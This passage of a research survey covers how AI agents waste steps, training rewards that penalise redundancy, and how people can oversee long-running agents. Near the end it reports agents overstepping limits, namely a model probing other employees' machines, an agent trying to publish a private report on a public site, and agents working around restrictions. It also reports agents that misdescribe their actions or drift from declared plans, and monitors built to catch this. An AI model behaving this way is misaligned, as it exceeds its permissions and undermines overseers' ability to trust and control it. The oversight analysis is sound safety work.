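| 10 | Put the knife on the side table | The knife isn't on the table | Necessary |

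Wen and colleagues use these labels in three ways. A successful run loses reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps, which is 40% here. Necessary steps earn extra credit. Every fifth training round, the agent also learns from edited runs, including successful ones with the redundant steps cut out. Leaving out the edited runs hurt performance more than leaving out the extra credit.

With TrajEvolve, the small model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.5% under GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded on 82.0%, compared with 65.9%. Successful runs were also shorter, taking 7.9 steps instead of 11.3 on ALFWorld and 5.2 instead of 12.6 on WebShop. GiGPO, a rival method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different runs, achieved most of that saving without deletion labels, taking 8.8 steps on ALFWorld and 5.3 on WebShop.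 TrajEvolve's main advantage over GiGPO was a higher success rate.

Replaying runs lengthens training, which took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO. Replaying also requires an environment that software can reset and that responds the same way each time.

### Tracing the evidence behind an answer

Like other deletion tests, TrajEvolve can't evaluate steps that only gather information, so it keeps them all by default. That makes it a poor fit for deep search agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages, because almost all their steps gather information.

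CRISP instead looks for the smallest chain of evidence that supports the final answer. A large language model starts at the answer and works backwards. It marks a step as critical if the step supplied necessary evidence, or led directly to it, and no later critical step supplies the same evidence better. Because this takes one model call per step, Mo and colleagues trained a smaller model to label a whole run at once.

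The reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\left(1 + 0.1 \cdot \frac{K}{K + 0.7\,T}\right)$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $K$ is the number of critical steps, and $T$ is the number of other tool-using steps. The reward is therefore between 1 and 1.1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, no matter how short the run is.

| Training reward | BrowseComp: accuracy | Turns | HLE-Verified: accuracy | Turns |
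|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.2% | 31.0 | 33.0% | 9.9 |
| OTC | 29.4% | 21.2 | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| CRISP | 35.7% | 26.3 | 33.4% | 6.6 |

HLE-Verified consists of hard exam-style questions from many fields. On both benchmarks, CRISP saved fewer turns than OTC but kept accuracy roughly level with training on correctness alone. The agent's runs on HLE-Verified also stayed shorter after the researchers trained it further without the efficiency bonus.

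To test the labels, Mo and colleagues took 100 runs, removed the final answers and let the agent continue from all or part of each history. It answered 35% of the questions correctly with the full history, 33% with only the critical steps and 27% with only the other steps. As expected, the agent did better with the critical steps than with the others, but by only six questions.

It is unclear how much evidence the smaller model finds. Mo and colleagues report that its critical steps covered every listed evidence document in 85.6% of runs, but covered 79.8% of the documents on average. The two figures can't both be right under their definitions, because full coverage in 85.6% of runs would make the average at least 85.6%.

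### Three kinds of redundant call

Ye and colleagues began by studying how agents waste calls on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. They group redundant calls into three forms:

- Calls with no increment bring nothing new that the task needs. The agent may follow an irrelevant lead, confirm a settled fact, or make three calls where one would do.
- Repeated calls closely match an earlier call in tool, arguments and result.
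- Evidence gaps arise when a useful clue appears but the agent searches elsewhere. In one run, a link to the right World Bank table appeared in the results of six steps. The agent never opened it, and used all 20 permitted calls without answering.

Among 183 runs with some redundancy, 91% had calls that added nothing, 63% had repeated calls and 42% had evidence gaps. The rarer forms of redundancy were associated with more wrong answers. Agents answered wrongly in 42% of the runs with calls that added nothing and 74% of the runs with evidence gaps, although hard questions may cause both the gaps and the errors.

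An LLM judge marked as removable 61.0% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter base model made before this training. This figure doesn't estimate wasted work as defined here, because the judge saw the correct answer and the whole run, and it also counted calls that the agent could have merged. The judge marked almost all the calls that a mechanical test flagged as near-identical, but the test flagged only about a sixth of the calls, so the judge's other labels have less support.

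### A setting for how much to search

CARE-PO, the training method, compares the number of calls with a budget for each task. Before training starts, a language model reduces a recorded successful run to its essential steps, and their number becomes the budget $B$. The reward is:

$$R = V\left[1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\right], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

$V$ is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.30 for a wrong one, as partial credit for the evidence the agent found. $S$ is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice, and $\text{Cov}$ is the share of the required evidence that the agent found. The tanh function keeps the term in brackets between 0.5 and 1.5, so a wrong answer scores at most 0.45, less than any correct answer.

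The value of $\gamma$ depends on whether the prompt specifies low or high effort, and low effort penalizes calls more heavily. Suppose the budget is four calls and the agent finds all the evidence and answers correctly. If it uses exactly four calls, it earns 1.00 under either setting. If it uses eight, it earns about 0.55 at low effort and 0.71 at high effort. One trained model learns both settings, so users can choose between them without retraining it.

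To prevent the collapse seen with OTC, Ye and colleagues also add a known successful run to each group of attempts. If all the agent's own attempts fail without using tools, they still rate poorly against the successful run. The researchers' models kept using tools throughout training.

| Model size | GAIA before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
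| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The setting reliably changes the number of calls, but the high setting was more accurate only for the middle model. A user who selects high effort may get more searching without better answers.

For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, 58.5% of the reduction in calls came from runs that would have reached the 20-call limit, almost all of which ended in wrong answers. The judge classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats, but 21% as necessary. The loss of necessary calls was clearer on four sets of shorter questions, all of which the same model answered less accurately. On one set, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort.

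Stating a call budget in the prompt didn't work. The 9-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls, and its success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. Ye and colleagues also tried DEPO, which trains on recorded runs and favors efficient ones. It reduced calls by 8.7%, but the success rate fell to 34.7%. They reimplemented this competing method themselves, so the result is weak evidence against DEPO.

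### Remembering what has already failed

Some wasted work comes from poor memory, which penalising waste doesn't fix directly. LAMB trains the model to imitate expert actions and trains its memory to predict both hidden facts in the simulator and the outcomes of actions. It doesn't penalise waste during training.

The memory has a shared part for what the agent has observed and eight parts for competing hypotheses. For example, an agent looking for a laptop may have ruled out the dresser but still be considering the bed, a drawer and a shelf. After each action, the memory compares the result with what each hypothesis predicted and updates the hypotheses.

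On ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues classed 16.4% of LAMB's actions as redundant, compared with 34.1% for PABU, a competing method that stores its memory as text. Failed retries made up 20% of PABU's actions and none of LAMB's. But LAMB's runs averaged 13.9 actions and PABU's averaged 13.2, so a lower share of redundant actions doesn't guarantee less work.

On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, PABU had a lower redundancy rate than LAMB (4.7% compared with 9.5%). Ding and colleagues attribute this to PABU failing to complete many of the complex tasks, where redundancy tends to build up. LAMB succeeded on 83.5% of the tasks and PABU on 61.5%.

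Removing the hypotheses from LAMB lengthened its average ALFWorld run to 17.0 actions, so the hypotheses seem to help. However, Gemini 3 Flash, a general model with no training on these games, succeeded on 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with LAMB's 92.5%, so a stronger model may need less help with memory.

### What the training signals get wrong

| Method | What it needs | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
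| TrajEvolve | An environment that software can replay, and an automatic test of success | Calls an unlucky search redundant |
| CRISP | Known answers, and a language model to label evidence | Gives no credit for ruling out a wrong answer |
| CARE-PO | Known answers, a successful run for each task, and a language model to set budgets | Removes necessary calls on short tasks |
| LAMB | Expert actions, and access to the simulator's hidden facts | May copy the experts' unnecessary actions |

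TrajEvolve and CRISP both judge exploration in hindsight. In the knife example, a drawer was a sensible place to look, but the searches count as redundant because the knife was elsewhere. TrajEvolve's exemption for gathering information doesn't apply, because opening a drawer changes the environment. CRISP's instructions exclude steps that "only rule out an incorrect option".

In the sales example, 0.7 of the 1.7 checks in the best investigation, or about 41%, would count as useless in hindsight, even though no agent with the same information could have chosen better.

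This doesn't necessarily teach an agent to guess. Under CRISP's reward, an agent that guesses without investigating and is right half the time gets at most 0.55 on average, while one that investigates and always answers correctly gets at least 1. The labels can also teach something useful, such as where knives usually are. The risk of teaching an agent to guess grows with the size of the penalty. When Mo and colleagues raised the weight on non-critical steps from 0.7 to 1.0, turns fell only from 6.6 to 6.2, and accuracy dropped by 1.2 percentage points.

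Weighting correctness above efficiency protects only what the reward measures. If the reward depends only on when the sales report arrives, TrajEvolve would label a database backup redundant. Training on that label would make the agent less likely to make backups, a precaution most users would want.

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and approve work that only looks purposeful. The judge used by Zeng and colleagues did this with many retries of blocked actions. Training against such a judge could reward an agent for making its retries look different. CRISP's bonus has a related weakness because it depends on the share of critical steps, not their number. A run of twelve steps earns the same bonus as a run of three if every step in both is marked critical.

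CRISP's agents show no sign of having exploited this, because their runs became shorter. But the reported rise in the share of critical steps, from 42% to 53% on HLE-Verified, comes from the same model that supplied the training reward, so fewer turns at similar accuracy are better evidence of improvement.

### A controller that has yet to be tested

A separate program could adjust an agent's behaviour during the run, without retraining the agent. Weinberger and Hozez propose a controller that would monitor signals such as test results, repeated commands and money spent. The controller could change the agent's reasoning effort, block a repeated call, request more evidence or stop the run.

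For each permitted action $a$ in the current state $s$, the controller would predict the remaining cost $\hat{c}$ and the chance of success $\hat{p}$, then choose:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \hat{c}(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{p}(s,a) \ge p_{\min}$$

The minimum $p_{\min}$ would come from how often comparable runs succeed without the controller. Suppose that rate is 95%, and an agent has an untested fix with an 80% chance of being right. Stopping there costs nothing more, but 80% is below the minimum. If a 50-cent test raises the chance to 96%, and a further \$1 of testing raises it to 97%, the controller would choose the 50-cent test because it is the cheapest option that meets the minimum.

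Weinberger and Hozez would start with fixed rules. The controller could block an agent from rerunning a test that has already passed if the code hasn't changed, and could prevent it from stopping on an ambiguous task before it has inspected the project's files. They would then train a small statistical model on past runs, and move to reinforcement learning only later.

They tested a simpler controller on five coding tasks. In DeepSeek Harness, which used a high reasoning setting by default, the controller cut the average cost from 27.5 to 4.9 cents per run. Adjusting effort alone accounted for about 91% of that saving. In Claude Code, the full controller saved only about 27%. The agent in DeepSeek Harness solved every task with and without the controller, so the test shows that the controller can reduce excessive effort on easy work, but not that it can detect when difficult work needs more.

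The proposed version would depend on good predictions, which are hard to obtain. In BAGEN, training improved a model's forecasts, but most of the benefit disappeared on other tasks. A controller with poor forecasts could stop a useful investigation while wrongly predicting that stopping would not reduce the chance of success.

### Better service, or shorter routes?

These experiments mostly show agents reaching a benchmark's goal in fewer steps. An ALFWorld instruction names an object and where it should go, and the game checks only whether the object ends up there. GAIA and BrowseComp each ask for one correct answer. None of the tests includes a user with an unstated wish, penalises the agent for building an unwanted dashboard, or rewards it for taking a precaution. An agent could therefore do well on all of them and still misunderstand people's requests.

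Some of the savings should still carry over to real users. Repeating an identical search or retrying an action that can't work is useless for almost any goal, and cutting such calls produced the largest part of CARE-PO's savings. The benchmarks give little or no credit for second opinions, backups or tests, so it is less clear that users would welcome their removal.

The agents in these experiments also used much smaller models than the leading ones, and most of the tasks were household games, shopping or question answering. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their reward requires goals that software can grade, and they name tasks without a single criterion for success as a next step. Most requests to an office agent, such as fixing a late report without breaking anything else, have no single criterion.

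## What can people overseeing a long-running agent check?

A person can recognise unwanted work that software can't grade, because they know what they asked for and why. But nobody can watch every action of an agent that works all night. Suppose the user in the sales example hands over the task at six in the evening and comes back at nine the next morning. There are three points at which they can check the work:

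| Point of oversight | What the user can catch | What they will probably miss | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The port and the dashboard, before any work starts | An index that won't help, because nobody knows the cause yet | A few minutes |
| Confirming during the run | A wrong diagnosis, before the agent builds on it | Useless steps between confirmations | Interruptions, and delay if the user is away |
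| Reviewing the record | Repeated steps and unrequested changes | Details buried in a long record | Minutes to many hours, after the agent has done the work |

### Approving the plan

A plan is short and shows whole sub-tasks instead of single commands, so the user can strike out an unneeded dashboard in seconds, before the agent starts building it. If the user can't yet judge whether an index is needed, the plan can make it conditional: "Add an index only if one query turns out to be slow." The user can then approve the plan without committing the agent to a useless step.

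People seem to review plans more critically than requests to approve single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. However, rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a small change, and the figure doesn't show whether people notice unnecessary work in a plan.

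An experiment with older models gives less reason for confidence. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, along with an agent's plan for each. Three of the plans had flaws, and on those tasks participants' trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. Most people trusted a flawed plan because it looked plausible.

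About half of the participants could edit the plans, with mixed results. One flawed plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to 10–13%. But people also edited the three correct plans and made them slightly worse on average. On one of these tasks, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. The most common edit was deleting a step, so some participants probably removed steps that the task needed. Those who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration.

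These participants worked from task descriptions the researchers had written, so unlike a real user, they had no wishes of their own to compare the plan with. The experiment is good evidence that people miss technical flaws in a plan, but it can't show how well the sales user would spot a dashboard they don't want.

### Does the agent follow the plan?

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents do so, using three open-weight models on four benchmarks. In the basic setup, the model wrote a plan, the harness added it to the agent's context, and the agent chose its actions one at a time, with nothing forcing it to keep to the plan. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the planned order.

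| Benchmark | Runs that kept to the plan | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household games) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

The ranges cover the three models. Agents kept to longer plans less often, which is a bad sign for work that lasts all night.

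The exact percentages are uncertain. When two people labelled 100 of the household runs, their agreement with the program was only about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with each other was hardly higher, so even a careful reader can't easily tell whether an agent has followed its plan. The models were also fairly small, and leading models may follow their plans more faithfully.

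Leaving the plan can also be the right decision, for example if the log shows that the index won't help. This test allows any number of extra actions between the planned steps, although extra actions matter more for wasted work than skipped steps do. An agent that did everything on the list and also built a dashboard would pass.

A harness can enforce a plan by giving the agent one part at a time. On the household games, splitting the task into sub-goals this way raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 48% to 84%. Running several competing plans as well and keeping the most promising result raised it to 92%, so part of the total gain came from extra attempts.

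Strict enforcement would also hold the agent to a bad plan. For the sales report, a looser rule would probably work better. The agent could drop a sub-task if it reported the reason, but would have to ask before starting one the user hasn't approved.

A plan that reads well isn't a good sign that the work will succeed either. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade the plans for the household games from 0 to 3, and the correlation between grade and success was never above 0.18. Most plans got high grades, though, which limits how strong the correlation could be.

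### Requests that people stop reading

Many harnesses stop during a run to ask for permission to run a command or change a file. These requests could give the user hundreds of chances to catch useless work, but in practice people stop reading them.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

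Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and people working on their own code may be more careful. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% within a session looks like fatigue.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

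Users also can't judge some requests from what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to how users reviewed actions. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions to run without prompts. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to learn what they were approving.

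Even an attentive user would catch little wasted work by reviewing permission requests, because these requests are about whether an action is allowed, not whether anybody needs it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. An agent asked to fix a report may be able to build an unrequested dashboard with the access it already has.

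A better approval request would show what the action is part of. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a proposed action to the earlier ones it builds on and shows their combined consequence. The screen is meant to catch forbidden outcomes, but it could also help people spot wasted work. A message such as "This is the ninth file for a new dashboard" would help the sales user far more than the file's name.

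### Choosing where to confirm

The timing of requests matters if people can read only a few of them carefully. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven of them disliked seeing the result only at the end. When something had gone wrong, participants usually checked whether the result was right, looked through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while it redid the rest.

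The researchers turned this routine into a formula. If the user last confirmed step $i$ and will next confirm step $j$, the expected time to finish the task is:

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\,\big[D_m + F_m + R_m + T^*(m-1)\big]$$

$P$ is the chance that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ is right, and $Q_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. If there is an error, the user spends $D_m$ finding it and $F_m$ explaining the correction, then waits $R_m$ while the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$. $T^*$ is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program can work backwards from the last step to calculate which placement of confirmations minimizes the total expected time.

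Frequent confirmations take time even when nothing is wrong, while rare ones leave more steps to search and redo after an error. In the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues used, each step had an 87.5% chance of being right, so all eight steps would be right only about 34% of the time. The program that places the confirmations would use fewer of them with a more reliable agent.

In a test of the formula, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the calculated confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The calculated confirmations cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

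Nearly all the benefit came from catching early mistakes. The extra confirmations cut the time taken by about 29% when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was near the end. The average also seems to cover only runs where the researchers had planted an error, and extra confirmations can only add time to a run without one.

The formula needs two changes for a long, unattended run. It should not count the time the agent spends redoing work as the user's time if the user is asleep rather than waiting. It should also count the delay while the agent waits for a confirmation, since a question at two in the morning could stop it for seven hours. The sales user would do better to stay for the first ten minutes, while the agent reads the log and times the queries, and confirm the diagnosis before going home. That is early enough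 to catch the mistakes that would waste the most work. The agent can leave anything hard to undo until morning.

The formula also classes each step as either right or wrong, so a well-made dashboard would pass even if the user didn't want it. To catch such unwanted work, overseers have to confirm that the user wants the next piece of work, as well as that the last piece was correct.

A task can fail even when the plan is correct, so checking the agent's actions during the run can help. In one task used by He and colleagues, the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick a trip that didn't match the request. Only 3–6% of runs succeeded when the agent worked alone, compared with 22–23% when people could step in. Most people still missed the mistake, apparently because they hadn't compared the trip with the task description.

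### Reviewing the record

An agent that runs overnight may leave hundreds of steps to review. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a systematic way to judge them. It splits 305 computer tasks into 2,814 sub-goals, each of which depends on the one before. For every step in a run, annotators recorded which sub-goal it targeted, whether that sub-goal was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it.

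Some steps from the sales run might look like this:

| Step | Sub-goal targeted | Feasible? | Advanced? | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens last night's log | Find the cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Times the slowest query | Find the cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the same log again | Find the cause | Yes | No | No |
| Tries to move the start time without the password | Change the schedule | No | – | – |
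| Installs a charting library | None | – | – | – |

The questions distinguish between problems that need different remedies. Opening the log again is repetition, and the failed attempt on the schedule means somebody has to supply a password. The charting library serves none of the sub-goals, so the user should ask why it is there.

Annotators took 5 to 20 hours per task to judge a run this carefully. At \$60 an hour, that would cost \$300 to \$1,200, far more than most runs are worth. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could do it. The best one, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, read each run in a single request for about 82 cents. The scores below combine precision and recall and are out of 100.

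| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | A second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal does the step target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the sub-goal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step advance it? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete it? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model was almost as good as a person at identifying what a step was for, but much worse at judging whether the step made progress. It also underestimated how many cases were infeasible, labelling only 5.1% that way, while people labelled 15.3%. A user who relied on it would therefore miss much of the work spent on infeasible sub-goals, which can be considerable. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible sub-goal it attempted, while Claude Opus 5 gave up after 9.5.

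Someone who checks only the finished work can miss wasted steps, even when the agent is strong. In one run, Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but got stuck along the way, once spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

A language model could first list how many steps each sub-goal took and which steps served none. The user would then read only the parts that look odd. But the user still has to check the list of sub-goals, because this method assumes the list is right. If "build a dashboard" is on the list, installing a charting library counts as advancing a feasible sub-goal, even if the user doesn't need a dashboard.

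### Handing sub-tasks to other agents

Some harnesses let one agent split up a task and pass the parts to others, which makes it easier for them to miss what the user wanted. Suppose the lead agent tells a second agent to "speed up the sales query" without mentioning that the report has to arrive by morning. The second agent spends three hours cutting the query from four minutes to two. It has followed its instruction, but the report is still late because the shops send their sales figures late.

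Each handover can lose a little more of what the user wanted. If a detail such as "don't touch the database before six" has a 90% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 73% chance of surviving three. Later agents may not notice that anything is missing. When Menon and colleagues had models take over a run that had already drifted from its goal, many continued in the wrong direction.

Splitting up work can also duplicate it. If two agents need to know what caused the delay, both may read the log and time the queries. Each run looks sensible on its own, so someone will notice the waste only by comparing them.

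Plans for divided work may also be longer than necessary. In one arrangement that Oota and colleagues tested, a lead agent handed sub-goals to workers. Its plans for the household games averaged 10 to 13 steps, compared with about four when a single agent planned as it went. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the divided version won 84% of the games but completed its whole plan in only 37%. If both figures come from the same runs, the agents won at least 47% of the games without finishing the plan, so the remaining steps were unnecessary. Dividing the work still won more games than planning step by step, which won 63%.

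A short record that travels with each sub-task would prevent some of this. For the investigation, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The sales team needs the report when it starts work at seven |
| Requester | The lead agent, for the sales manager |
| Expected result | The cause of last night's delay, with the log lines that show it |
| Budget | 20 minutes and \$1 |
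| Stopping condition | Stop once the cause is clear, or report back if the log doesn't show it |

An agent that knows a task's purpose, such as getting a report out by seven, can notice that a faster query won't achieve it. With the requester's name, the agent knows whom to ask, and the user can trace any sub-task back to a person. If a sub-task can't be traced to anyone, an agent may have made it up. Before they start, other agents can search the expected results of existing tasks to see whether somebody is already looking for the same thing.

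If the lead agent has misread the request, however, it will record the wrong purpose and every other agent will work towards it. Keeping the user's original message next to the lead agent's version would at least let the other agents compare the two.

### Unexplained work as a warning sign

When a reviewer finds work that doesn't seem to serve any request, the cause is usually an ordinary mistake, such as reading a file twice, guessing wrong about what the user wanted, or losing track of the purpose in a handover. The 59 useless steps by Opus 5 wasted time, but Wang and colleagues don't report that the steps did any damage.

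Work without a purpose deserves more attention when it extends beyond the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a resource missing and began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, "without a good reason to do so". OpenAI rated the incident low in severity, but a user who sees something like this should find out immediately what the agent was doing. A second look at the sales log is less urgent to investigate.

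An action can have a clear purpose and still be unsafe. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public website, which would have served the goal of sharing it but also leaked it. OpenAI likewise found that its long-running model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish what the user had asked for. A reviewer who looks only for pointless work would miss both cases, so reviewers also need to check whether the agent had permission.

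OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would never approve. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the run and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

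The monitor is there for safety, but asking what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward is just as useful for finding wasted work, because it is easier to see that an agent is building a dashboard after reading forty of its commands than after reading one.

Overseers can ask an agent why it is taking a step, but its answer may be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues watched people supervise commercial agents, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one case, the activity list showed that the agent had chosen 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Such a mismatch isn't necessarily deception, since a model can describe its intended action without detecting that something else happened. Agents can also disclose problems openly. In its comments to the user, OpenAI's model described how it was getting around one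 of the restrictions.

The agent's summary of its work is worth reading, but the user should compare it with records the agent didn't write, such as the mail server's log or the list of changed files. If that list includes a folder of charts that the summary doesn't mention, the user should ask about that folder first.
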